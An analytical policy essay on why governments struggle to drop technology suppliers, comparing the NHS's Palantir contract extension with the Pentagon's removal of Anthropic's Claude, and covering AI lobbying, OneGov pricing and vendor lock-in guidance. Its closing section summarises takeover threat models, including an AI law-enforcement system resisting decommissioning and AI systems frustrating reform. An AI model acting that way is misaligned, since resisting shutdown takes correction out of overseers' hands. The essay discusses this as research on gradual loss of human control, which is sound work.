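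The Health and Social Care Committee questioned ministers and officials on June 16. Preet Kaur Gill, the minister responsible for the platform, apologized because NHS England had given incorrect information about who could see data on the platform to the National Data Guardian, an official who oversees how patients' information is used. She said that the error was in the documents and that the platform's safeguards had worked, according to Digital Health's *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access* (2026). *Minister insists ownership of patient data not being transferred to Palantir* (McDonald, 2026) reports that she also told the committee the NHS could not choose suppliers by political preference. The committee published a letter to Gill on July 9, and a new minister, James Frith, replied in September. Powell counts two committees that recommended against an extension.

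On November 16, Frith told MPs that Palantir would keep the contract until March 2029. The government would start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027, and the process would take about 18 months. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now*). He said foreign firms could bid but did not say whether Palantir could.

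If the government starts choosing a supplier in July 2027 and takes 18 months, it will finish in January 2029 and have about two months to move every hospital before Palantir's contract ends. If it starts in December, it will finish in June 2029, after the contract has ended. The contract allows two more one-year extensions, so ministers may face the same decision again.

The Good Law Project, another campaign group, called the announcement "an incredible government climbdown", according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*, and Palantir called it good news for patients. Both had some reason to be pleased, since Palantir could have lost the contract in 2027 or kept it until 2031.

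### Had the platform helped patients?

One explanation for the extension is that the platform worked. NHS England reported on its website that 111,589 additional patients had undergone procedures in operating theaters, a figure quoted in Foxglove's *UK Government and Palantir must correct public record*. NHS England calculates these benefits by comparing a hospital's performance before and after it adopts the software.

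Such a comparison can credit the software with changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a hospital performed 1,000 operations a month before adopting the software and 1,050 afterwards. NHS England's method would attribute the extra 50 to the software. But if hospitals without it also performed 5 percent more over the same period, as they might while recovering from the pandemic, the software probably added none.

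On June 6, 2026, NHS England added a statement to its website that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. Three days later, Gill (2026) told an MP in a written answer that the platform was partly responsible for more than 100,000 additional patients having procedures. "Partly" made her claim more cautious, but she was still claiming an effect that NHS England had said it could not demonstrate.

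Members of the public and journalists complained to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks how public bodies use statistics. In July, the regulator announced that NHS England would put a warning on the main page and encourage clearer labels on its public claims (*NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, 2026). It was satisfied that NHS England's chief statistician was independent, but wanted statisticians to have more influence over what ministers and press officers said. According to BMJ Group's *Palantir*, the statistical teams had not cleared the figures before NHS England published them.

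The best independent evidence concerns OPTICA, a tool that helps hospitals discharge patients who are well enough to leave. An opinion article in Computer Weekly claimed that OPTICA had cut the average discharge delay by 28 percent in the trusts that adopted it. The Health Foundation (2026), a health charity and research body, analyzed published discharge data and found no evidence of a measurable improvement among trusts using the tool. It sent its results to the regulator, which noted the finding in its reply. The platform's other tools may still be useful, and OPTICA may have helped particular wards.

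Foxglove reported that about a third of trusts using Palantir's tools were performing fewer operations than before they adopted them. This is also a before-and-after comparison, so strikes or building work could explain the falls, just as recovery from the pandemic could explain the rises.

NHS England has commissioned Imperial College London to evaluate the platform, but the final report isn't due until 2029, when the extended contract ends. NHS England says trusts' different starting dates make it hard to compare them with a control group. But the staggered dates could also make a fair comparison easier, because trusts that had not yet joined could serve as a control group for those that had.

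The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, is studying how the NHS integrates patient records. The office's *Integrating patient records* mentions the platform as part of that work, and its *Work in progress* schedules the study for the winter of 2026–27. The study does not appear among the office's latest reports up to December 2, so ministers extended the contract without an audit or a completed evaluation.

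They may have sincerely believed that the platform helped. But its benefits would be a reason to keep the platform rather than its supplier, unless no other company could provide it in time.

### How hard would it have been to leave?

The Financial Times reported before the announcement that the government's review had "concluded it is not practical to replace Palantir within the next four months". That is probably true, because over 100 trusts had joined the platform, and a new supplier would have to connect their systems, rebuild their tools and train their staff.

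But the contract may not have required a replacement by March 2027. In *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract*, Tom Hegarty (2026), Foxglove's head of communications, reads the contract's termination section as obliging Palantir to support the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. If he is right, the support could have lasted until March 2029, the same date ministers chose.

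The main difference was that ending the contract and relying on the support period would have committed ministers to start looking for a successor immediately, and they could not easily have changed their minds. An extension let them postpone the search until late 2027. It may also have let more hospitals join and Palantir develop new tools, which a support period might not cover.

Leaving would still have been expensive because the platform runs on Foundry, which Palantir owns. NHS England owns the tools it commissioned and the data model, which defines how records fit together, and hospitals keep patients' main records in other systems. But a new supplier would have to make the NHS's tools work on different software. The £25 million deal of 2023 suggests how much this might cost, since it gave Palantir up to a year to move projects that already used its own software.

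NHS England had long said that it was protected from dependence on a single supplier. It cited the contract's short initial term, its right to export data at any time, the terms for moving to another supplier and its staff's growing skills. These protections may make a planned move possible, but ministers still did not feel able to leave in 2027. The government was also partly responsible for the four-month deadline, because it had known the date since signing the contract and did not finish its review until late 2026.

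Officials also made leaving harder by encouraging hospitals to join. Merron (2026), a health minister in the House of Lords, said in February that the program aimed to help 85 percent of trusts adopt the platform by March 2026. Official planning guidance expected every trust to be using it by 2028–29, although the government had committed to Palantir only until 2027. Ahmed (2026) had said in January that NHS England had not formally mandated the platform, but the guidance may have seemed much like a mandate to hospital managers.

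In the London Review of Books, Peter Geoghegan and Lucas Amin cited a health department official who said that 52 of the 139 trusts live on the platform in June 2026 used none of its applications. If that is correct, leaving would have disrupted fewer hospitals than the official total suggests. Some hospitals already had alternatives. Dark reports that the NHS in Greater Manchester rejected Palantir's tools because it considered its own to be years ahead.

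Another British department, the housing ministry, did stop using Palantir. In 2022 the company built a free system for Homes for Ukraine, a program that housed refugees from the war. The ministry then gave Palantir two contracts worth £10 million in total, although officials feared that they were not the best value, according to Tech Monitor's account of a National Audit Office report. The ministry later moved the work to a system run by its own staff, and says this has saved millions of pounds. The Homes for Ukraine system was much smaller than the NHS platform, but the ministry also had to keep serving refugees during the change.

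### Did lobbying or officials' interests decide it?

Palantir had tried hard to secure its position in the health service. In 2022, a leaked paper described a strategy of "buying its way" into the NHS if its bids failed, according to Computing. The company also hired Global Counsel before winning the platform contract. By November 2026, its senior vice president in Britain was Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the governing Labour Party who now sits in the House of Lords. The Nerve, a British news outlet, reported that he had joined in September, two months before the decision.

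*Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs on the morning of the announcement, calling the extension a "certainty" and explaining how the company would use the extra time to prepare for future contracts. This suggests that Palantir knew or guessed what ministers would say, but it doesn't show that the company persuaded them.

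Palantir's opponents lobbied too. Foxglove, the Good Law Project and doctors' groups campaigned for years, two parliamentary committees took their side, and British software companies wanted the work. Becker's theory of competing pressure groups fits this case better than Olson's account of scattered taxpayers who never organize. Palantir still had the most money directly at stake. If spending were spread evenly over the seven years, a two-year extension would be worth about £94 million.

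Lobbying alone is unlikely to explain why Palantir kept the NHS contract, given the company's other results that year. In May, the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, blocked a £50 million deal between Palantir and the city's police. The police had previously paid Palantir less than £500,000 and had not offered the larger contract to competitors. Palantir began legal action. The company had the same connections in Westminster when it lost that deal and the refugee contract, but neither contract involved a national hospital system that was already running on its software.

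The officials who built and ran the platform also had a stake in it, because its failure would have damaged their reputations. Dunn and Smallwood (2022), in *Federated Data Platforms programme*, made NHS England's chief data and analytics officer, Ming Tang, directly accountable for the program. NHS England's staff also build and maintain many of its national tools, the kind of skilled work that Dunleavy expects senior officials to value.

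This stake may explain why NHS England presented before-and-after figures so favorably and pressed hospitals to join. Campaigners at medconfidential complain in *The debate around last week's Palantir Debate in Westminster Hall* that the health department controlled almost everything the public heard about the platform. But officials wanted the platform to succeed, and if Palantir's reputation was discouraging hospitals, a different supplier might have served them as well or better. Ministers made the final decision, although they relied on a review of uptake and benefits that must have drawn heavily on NHS England's information.

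The cost and disruption of switching best explain why ministers did not leave in 2027. Officials had increased both by expanding the platform before anyone had shown that it worked, and ministers let the deadline get close before deciding. Lobbying may have made an extension easier to choose, but no direct evidence shows that it changed the result. Pressure from MPs and campaigners probably explains why the government promised a new tender at all, since a minister who cared only about avoiding disruption could have extended the contract without mentioning 2029.

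### How did the Pentagon remove Claude?

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Claude was available on classified networks through a partnership with Palantir, and news reports in early 2026 described it as part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software for combining intelligence and identifying possible targets. Palantir was the main supplier of that system, and Anthropic provided one component.

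Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of a later court opinion.

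On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which threatened much more of its business than the loss of the contract itself. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2.

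Anthropic could have kept its contract by accepting the Pentagon's terms, but it gave up the work rather than remove two restrictions. It then went to court to fight a label that could drive away other customers, so the lawsuits are not a clear case of a supplier resisting its removal. Public choice theory usually expects a supplier to want its product used more, but in this dispute the supplier wanted more limits on the use of AI than the customer did.

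The Pentagon also seems to have valued Anthropic's technology even while rejecting it. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for sensitive tasks.

### The two court rulings

On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. She permanently blocked the supply chain designation in the case before her. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the company won four of its five claims. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* explains that Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. She objected because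 the punishment went far beyond choosing another company.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, by two votes to one, in a separate case about a designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority said the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. It accepted that the company might have good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

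Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and measures. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the appeals court's ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Anthropic could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to review its loss.

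About eight months after the designation and about two months after the deadline, a spokesperson confirmed to MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement did not include the date staff last used Claude, so they may have stopped some time before the spokesperson confirmed it.

### Why could the Pentagon leave when the NHS did not?

The Pentagon already had other suppliers. In 2025 it had signed contracts of the same maximum size with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks. The Pentagon still had to test the new models and change the software around them.

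A language model is also easier to replace than a data platform in some ways. The old and new models can both take written instructions and return written answers, so a system like Maven can keep its data, maps and user accounts when the model changes. Staff still have to test the new model, because the same instruction can produce a worse answer. Replacing Foundry would mean changing both the system that connects the data and the tools that use it. Palantir connected the data in Maven, and the Pentagon did not have to replace Palantir to remove Claude.

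| | NHS and Palantir | Pentagon and Claude | Homes for Ukraine and Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to change supplier | MPs, campaigners and many doctors; ministers chose to wait | The president and the defense secretary | The housing ministry |
| Alternatives | Some local systems, but no national replacement ready | Rival AI companies already under contract | A system run by the ministry's staff |
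| Time allowed | Until March 2027, then extended to March 2029 | About six months | No public deadline |
| Result for the supplier | Keeps the contract until 2029 and may be able to bid again | Removed | Removed |
| Result for the work | Continues | Continues with other AI suppliers | Continues in-house |

Political will mattered at least as much as technology. Hegseth wanted to drop Anthropic and had the authority to order it, so officials had to find a way to meet a deadline. British ministers asked whether leaving their supplier was practical, and accepted a review's conclusion that it wasn't. If they had ordered NHS England in 2024 to prepare for a change of supplier in 2027, leaving might have been practical by then.

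The Pentagon may also have tolerated disruption that the NHS could not. Its leaders had accused Anthropic of endangering national security, which made a difficult transition easier to justify. A health minister who ordered a sudden change would risk delaying operations and being blamed for it.

Claude's removal therefore shows that a government can drop an AI supplier even when the supplier goes to court, but not that it can easily reduce its use of AI. The Pentagon changed suppliers to use AI with fewer contractual limits, and it gave the work to other AI companies. Anthropic's rivals gained from its removal, as Rapiscan's rivals did when Rapiscan lost its place at American airports. If the Pentagon had stopped using AI for the work and given it back to human analysts, OpenAI, Google and xAI would have lost out along with Anthropic.

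The British committees also wanted to change the supplier but keep the function. If a British company wins the new tender, it will replace Palantir, and hospitals will keep using a national data platform. A full rollback would mean closing the platform and returning to each hospital's own systems. Neither ministers nor the technology committee proposed that, though some doctors might welcome it.

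These cases are imperfect guides to what would happen if a government tried to take back authority it had given to AI in an emergency. The NHS platform is mainly data software that supports decisions hospital staff still make. It gives Palantir no legal power over patients, and the company may process their data only on NHS instructions. The Pentagon did not adopt Claude as an emergency program, and the dispute was partly about whether Claude could ever act without a human in command. Homes for Ukraine did begin in an emergency, and its ministry took the work back from Palantir. But that work was managing data about refugees and their hosts, so the ministry had to replace a computer system and had no decision-making power to recover.

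## Do AI companies and government agencies already act together to keep AI in use?

AI companies and government agencies openly cooperate to bring AI into government offices and to renew the agreements that supply it. People who talk about an AI lobby often confuse keeping these contracts with two other aims. One is influencing how governments regulate AI, which companies disagree about enough to have backed opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections. The other is keeping decisions with AI systems when officials could take them back, but no known lobbying report, contract or study shows anyone trying to do this.

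These aims can conflict. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contract work rather than let the military use Claude with fewer limits.

### What do AI companies lobby for?

From July to September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to the filings quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a quarterly record for the company. The three add up to $5.79 million; the $7.5 million in Infobae's headline comes from a watchdog group. Nvidia uses a different legal definition of lobbying, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

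Adding the first-half totals from Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* brings Anthropic's lobbying spending to $5.64 million over nine months and OpenAI's to $3.75 million. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Older technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. These press tallies leave out Palantir, which also lobbies.

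Most subjects in the filings concern rules. Anthropic listed a children's online safety bill, export controls, and a bill to make data centers pay for the electricity costs they create. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity tests for advanced models, and protection from antitrust law for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a filing doesn't show which side a company took on a bill or what it won.

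AI companies also lobby over government contracts, but the filings don't show how much they spent defending them. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer calls AI "a procurement relationship like defence" and lists separate fights over exports, infrastructure and liability. A year earlier, in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, Tony Samp, whose lobbying clients have included OpenAI, described the government as both a "gigantic potential customer" and a "public validator" of new technology. If he is right, a small federal contract could be worth more to a supplier than its price, because other customers would take it as an endorsement.

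The companies have not gotten everything they wanted, despite record spending. Congress refused to stop the states from regulating AI, and in June 2026 the government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns.

### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry's influence leads officials to put the industry's interests ahead of the public's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews for an early study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The interviewees were mostly from American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, but included one current and one former congressional staffer. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

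The most common answer, which came up in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. One example was the claim that regulation would let China win an AI race. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9.

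Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening.

The interviews show what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before the government had signed most of its large AI agreements. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, and a count of interviews can't show how often a tactic succeeded. Their questions were about regulation, so the answers provide little evidence of whether suppliers and agencies defend contracts together.

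Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026). The most common argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Two researchers labeled each article separately. At first, their labels matched exactly for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, so they settled many of them by discussion.

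The choice of articles also affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Two other recent papers also deal with rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines public comments to regulators.

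### Opposing campaigns in the 2026 elections

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on campaigns if they don't coordinate with the candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s* also lists Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and a Palantir co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, among the network's main backers.

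The super PAC Leading the Future supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI regulation, and its affiliated nonprofit has urged Congress to override state AI laws. The super PAC's advertisements are mostly about other issues, such as immigration and the economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

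A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Its group Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit in the network on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The two networks' election budgets therefore differed by more than their fundraising totals did.

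The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on AI safety. Bores lost. His race is the best evidence that AI money may have affected a result, but it is hard to say how much, because both networks spent heavily and it was only one race.

Leading the Future then became more cautious. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public anger about data centers and jobs had made its support a possible liability. The network also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes it harder to trace what the money bought.

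Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was the committees' biggest general-election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Some might have lost anyway, but the results fit Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that money predicts success only weakly.

### What followed the $1 offers?

Companies and agencies have cooperated most openly on purchasing. In April 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, started a program called OneGov to buy technology for the whole government at a discount. That August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered agencies their AI systems for almost nothing. The table compares these offers and the ones that followed with two larger military agreements.

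| Agreement | Price or maximum value | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first OneGov offer | $1 per agency | August 2025 to September 2026 |
| Anthropic's first OneGov offer | $1 per agency | August 2025 to October 2026, after a one-month extension |
| Google's first OneGov offer | $0.47 per agency | August 2025 to mid-November 2026, as reported |
| OpenAI's second OneGov agreement | Half price, charged by use | October 2026 to December 2028 |
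| Anthropic's second OneGov agreement | 40 percent off, charged by use | Announced October 2026 |
| Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Up to $200 million each | Signed in 2025; Anthropic has since been dropped |
| Army agreement with Palantir | Up to $10 billion | Ten years from 2025 |

The military figures are upper limits, and the government may spend much less. GSA claims that OneGov's AI agreements have given some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools and saved about $1.4 billion, or $400 per employee. But Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) notes that GSA calculated the savings against list prices and that nobody has audited them. An agency that would never have paid the list price did not save $400 per employee by paying $1. The 3.5 million figure counts employees with access to the tools, and doesn't show how many rely on them.

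OpenAI and GSA both had reasons to follow the $1 offer with a longer agreement. OpenAI said more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, and the new terms extend the offer to about 23 million people in federal, state, local and tribal government, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. GSA could promise agencies a known discount for 27 months, after Birgit Smeltzer, who directs its office for technology products, had said prices would "eventually increase" (FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*).

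Now that OpenAI charges by use instead of a flat fee, it earns more when agency staff use ChatGPT more. Suppose an agency's staff use ChatGPT enough to cost $10 million a year at list prices. Under the first offer, the agency paid $1 however much its staff used ChatGPT. Under the second, it pays half the list price, or $5 million, and doubling its use would double the bill. If the discount ended in 2029 and use stayed the same, the agency would pay $10 million. Charging by use therefore also gives the agency a new reason to ask whether each task is worth the money.

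Palantir began its work for the NHS with a £1 offer and later won a national contract. The OneGov offers could lead to later contracts in the same way, but they leave agencies freer to change suppliers. OpenAI's new agreement has no minimum order, and neither does Anthropic's, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Several rivals sell through the same program, and a language model is usually easier to replace than a data platform.

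### What do agencies gain from using AI?

Some officials have a professional interest in AI adoption even if they never deal with a supplier. GSA wants to act as a single buyer for agencies that used to negotiate separately, so its role grows with each agreement. Large agencies have a chief AI officer whose duties include promoting the use of AI. White House guidance from April 2025 also requires agencies to assess and track their adoption of AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. An official who has to track adoption will find it easier to report a new use than to explain why the agency abandoned one.

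Agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, which give a rough idea of how much that use has grown. The Government Accountability Office examined 11 agencies and found that their reported uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Reported uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. A small trial counts the same as a system that handles thousands of cases a day, and better reporting may explain some of the increase.

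Staff cuts give agencies a more practical reason to keep AI. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* notes that OneGov began while the Trump administration was reducing the federal workforce. Nextgov has since reported that the administration hopes AI can make up for some of the lost staff, according to the federal chief information officer. This suggests that agencies lost people first and then looked to AI for help. It does not show that they dismissed people because AI had already taken over the work.

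The order matters less once an office depends on the software. Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers who each decide 10 claims a day, and 30 of them leave. If AI summaries let the other 70 decide about 14 claims each, the office still decides about 1,000 a day. Without the software, it would fall another 300 claims behind each day until it hired more people. The office would depend on AI without having given it any authority, because the caseworkers would still make every decision.

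Some officials now speak of suppliers as partners. Anil Chaudhry, the Transportation Department's senior AI adviser, told government employees at a conference that "your success is contingent on your industry partner". He also said employees should be able to reverse the risks they took. One adviser's remarks are weak evidence of policy, but they show how an official can promote a supplier's involvement because he thinks it will help him do his job.

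People also move between AI companies and government. In the 100 articles they analyzed, Birhane and colleagues found ten cases of people moving between government and industry or holding conflicting roles, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, an official kept a stake in a company while in office. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had gone to work for Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In 2025 the Army Reserve made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time officers to advise it on technology. These moves give companies access and the government expertise it lacks, but they don't show that anyone changed a purchasing decision.

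### What does federal guidance say about relying on one supplier?

The government recognized the risk of dependence before the $1 offers began. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) had given similar instructions under Biden, so concern about dependence on suppliers was one of the few parts of AI policy that continued after the change of president.

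The 2025 memo applies at several stages of a purchase:

- **Before the contract:** Agencies should test products and look for anything that would make it expensive to leave. They should favor suppliers with open prices and no minimum spending.
- **In the contract:** Terms must reduce the risk that changing suppliers becomes too expensive. They can require the supplier to share its knowledge, let the agency move its data and models, and give the agency rights to code produced under the contract.
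- **During use:** Agencies should, where practicable, decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance.
- **At the end:** Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should work with the supplier to secure its data and anything else it has a right to keep.

These protections address many of the problems that kept Palantir in the NHS. But the memo lets agencies decide what is practicable, and agencies with the right to move their data may still lack the staff to do it. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after April 3, 2025, and extensions agreed after that date. It exempts intelligence agencies and AI used in national security systems, so it would not protect the military from dependence on Palantir in those systems.

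The guidance is also mostly about changing suppliers. An agency could follow all of it, replace one AI company with another, and still leave the same decisions to AI. The memo's examples of reasons to stop using a system are changes in cost, performance, the agency's needs or the supplier's terms. They don't include the end of an emergency, although an agency could treat that as a change in its needs.

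### Do the companies form a united coalition?

The opposing election campaigns are strong evidence that the industry is not united, at least on regulation. Anthropic paid to promote tougher oversight, while OpenAI's president financed a campaign against state rules. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, and AI companies had endorsed a letter in July on pacing AI development. A lobby that only wanted to sell as much AI as possible would have little reason to support either.

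Leading the Future also wants national rules, so OpenAI's call for them is weaker evidence of a split than it first appears. The networks disagree mainly about how strict those rules should be and whether states can add their own. Rival companies can also act together when they share an interest. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to police themselves through internal controls and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

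A company can favor rules on how firms develop AI and still defend its government contracts. GSA announced OpenAI's new agreement on September 10, the day after the company called for mandatory rules. Anthropic renewed its federal offer in October, less than two weeks before an election in which a network it had funded was supporting stricter oversight. These positions are consistent, because a law might require a developer to test a model before releasing it without affecting how much the government buys. Strict rules might even help an established supplier by reassuring officials who worry about using its products.

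AI companies that disagree over regulation can therefore still share an interest in government use of AI. In line with Olson's distinction between markets and lobbies, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for each agency's business, but both would lose if Congress told agencies to buy less AI. Their shared interest wouldn't extend to protecting a particular supplier, since OpenAI moved quickly to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic lost its place there.

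The companies' participation in OneGov does not show that they have organized to defend government use of AI. The program has the president's support and no powerful opponent, so they have not needed to. Its agencies and suppliers resemble two sides of an iron triangle, but there is little sign of the third side, a congressional committee that protects the program.

### Is anyone trying to keep decisions with AI?

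Direct evidence of this third aim would be easy to recognize. For example, a supplier might lobby against a bill that required a person to decide benefit claims, or an agency might ask Congress to let software keep approving payments after an emergency. The reported lobbying subjects include nothing like this, but they are broad enough that a company could have raised such a request in a meeting. Both studies of capture are about regulation, and neither examined such efforts.

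In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told regulators and bankers at the Federal Reserve that government had to embrace AI and that "it will be able to do everything better". Enthusiasm like this is the closest that public statements come to asking that officials be unable to overrule AI, but Altman was predicting what AI would be able to do and encouraging people to adopt it.

Charging by use gives suppliers a financial reason to want agencies to delegate more work to AI. Suppose an agency pays 5 cents in AI charges to have a benefit claim summarized for a caseworker, but $1 to have an AI system gather the records, check the rules and issue a decision. For a million claims a year, the supplier would earn $50,000 from the summaries and $1 million from the decisions. But a supplier might also fear being blamed for wrong decisions, or want to limit how customers use its systems,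 as Anthropic did. The financial incentive is a reason to watch for lobbying, but it doesn't show that any has happened.

The inventories could help show how much authority AI already has. Agencies must identify "high-impact" uses, including those where an AI system's output is the primary basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to services. That definition covers both a system that denies a claim automatically and one whose recommendation a caseworker approves after a few seconds. Readers could tell the two apart only if agencies also published how often staff overrule the system and whether they have the time and information to do so.

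## Would suppliers and agencies resist taking back authority given to AI in an emergency?

There is no well-documented case yet of a government giving an AI agent emergency decision-making power and then trying to take it back. It is only a hypothesis that, after a crisis, human organizations that profit from an AI system or rely on it will lobby to keep its authority in place, even when the original justification has gone.

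Each part of this hypothesis could turn out to be false. The organizations have to act, for example by lobbying or withholding information; benefiting isn't enough. They have to defend the AI system's authority to decide, so a company that fights for its contract while officials make the decisions doesn't count. The justification for that authority must also no longer hold, because an agency that keeps a system that still protects people is doing its job. The hypothesis predicts only that organizations will try to keep the system's authority, and organizations often fail to save programs even when they defend them well.

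### How much do its sources say about lobbying?

The hypothesis draws on two well-known accounts of how people could gradually lose control to AI, though both contain less about lobbying than one might expect.

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a future in which machine learning becomes very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime. People then lose the ability to steer society toward goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Christiano uses lobbying mainly as a comparison, writing that in the short run the forces taking control from humans would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. He also expects that companies using AI to pursue profit will end up capturing their regulators.

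In Christiano's essay, however, most of the resistance to reform comes from the AI systems. Millions of them pursue simple goals and together frustrate attempts to fix the problem, and in one example a law enforcement system tries to stop people from decommissioning it. The lobbying hypothesis doesn't require the AI to resist. The AI could shut down as soon as an official told it to, and the problem would be that no official gave the order. The essay also treats a cyberattack as one of the shocks that could make automated systems fail together, rather than as an occasion for giving them more power.

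*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the hypothesis. As Kulveit summarizes the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, economies and states serve people mostly because people are useful to them, and will serve people less well when human thinking stops being useful. Lobbying is one of several ways this could spread. The paper cites the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy, and notes that AI companies already have an incentive to oppose some regulation. It also predicts that companies replacing people with AI will use their growing wealth to win political support for the change.

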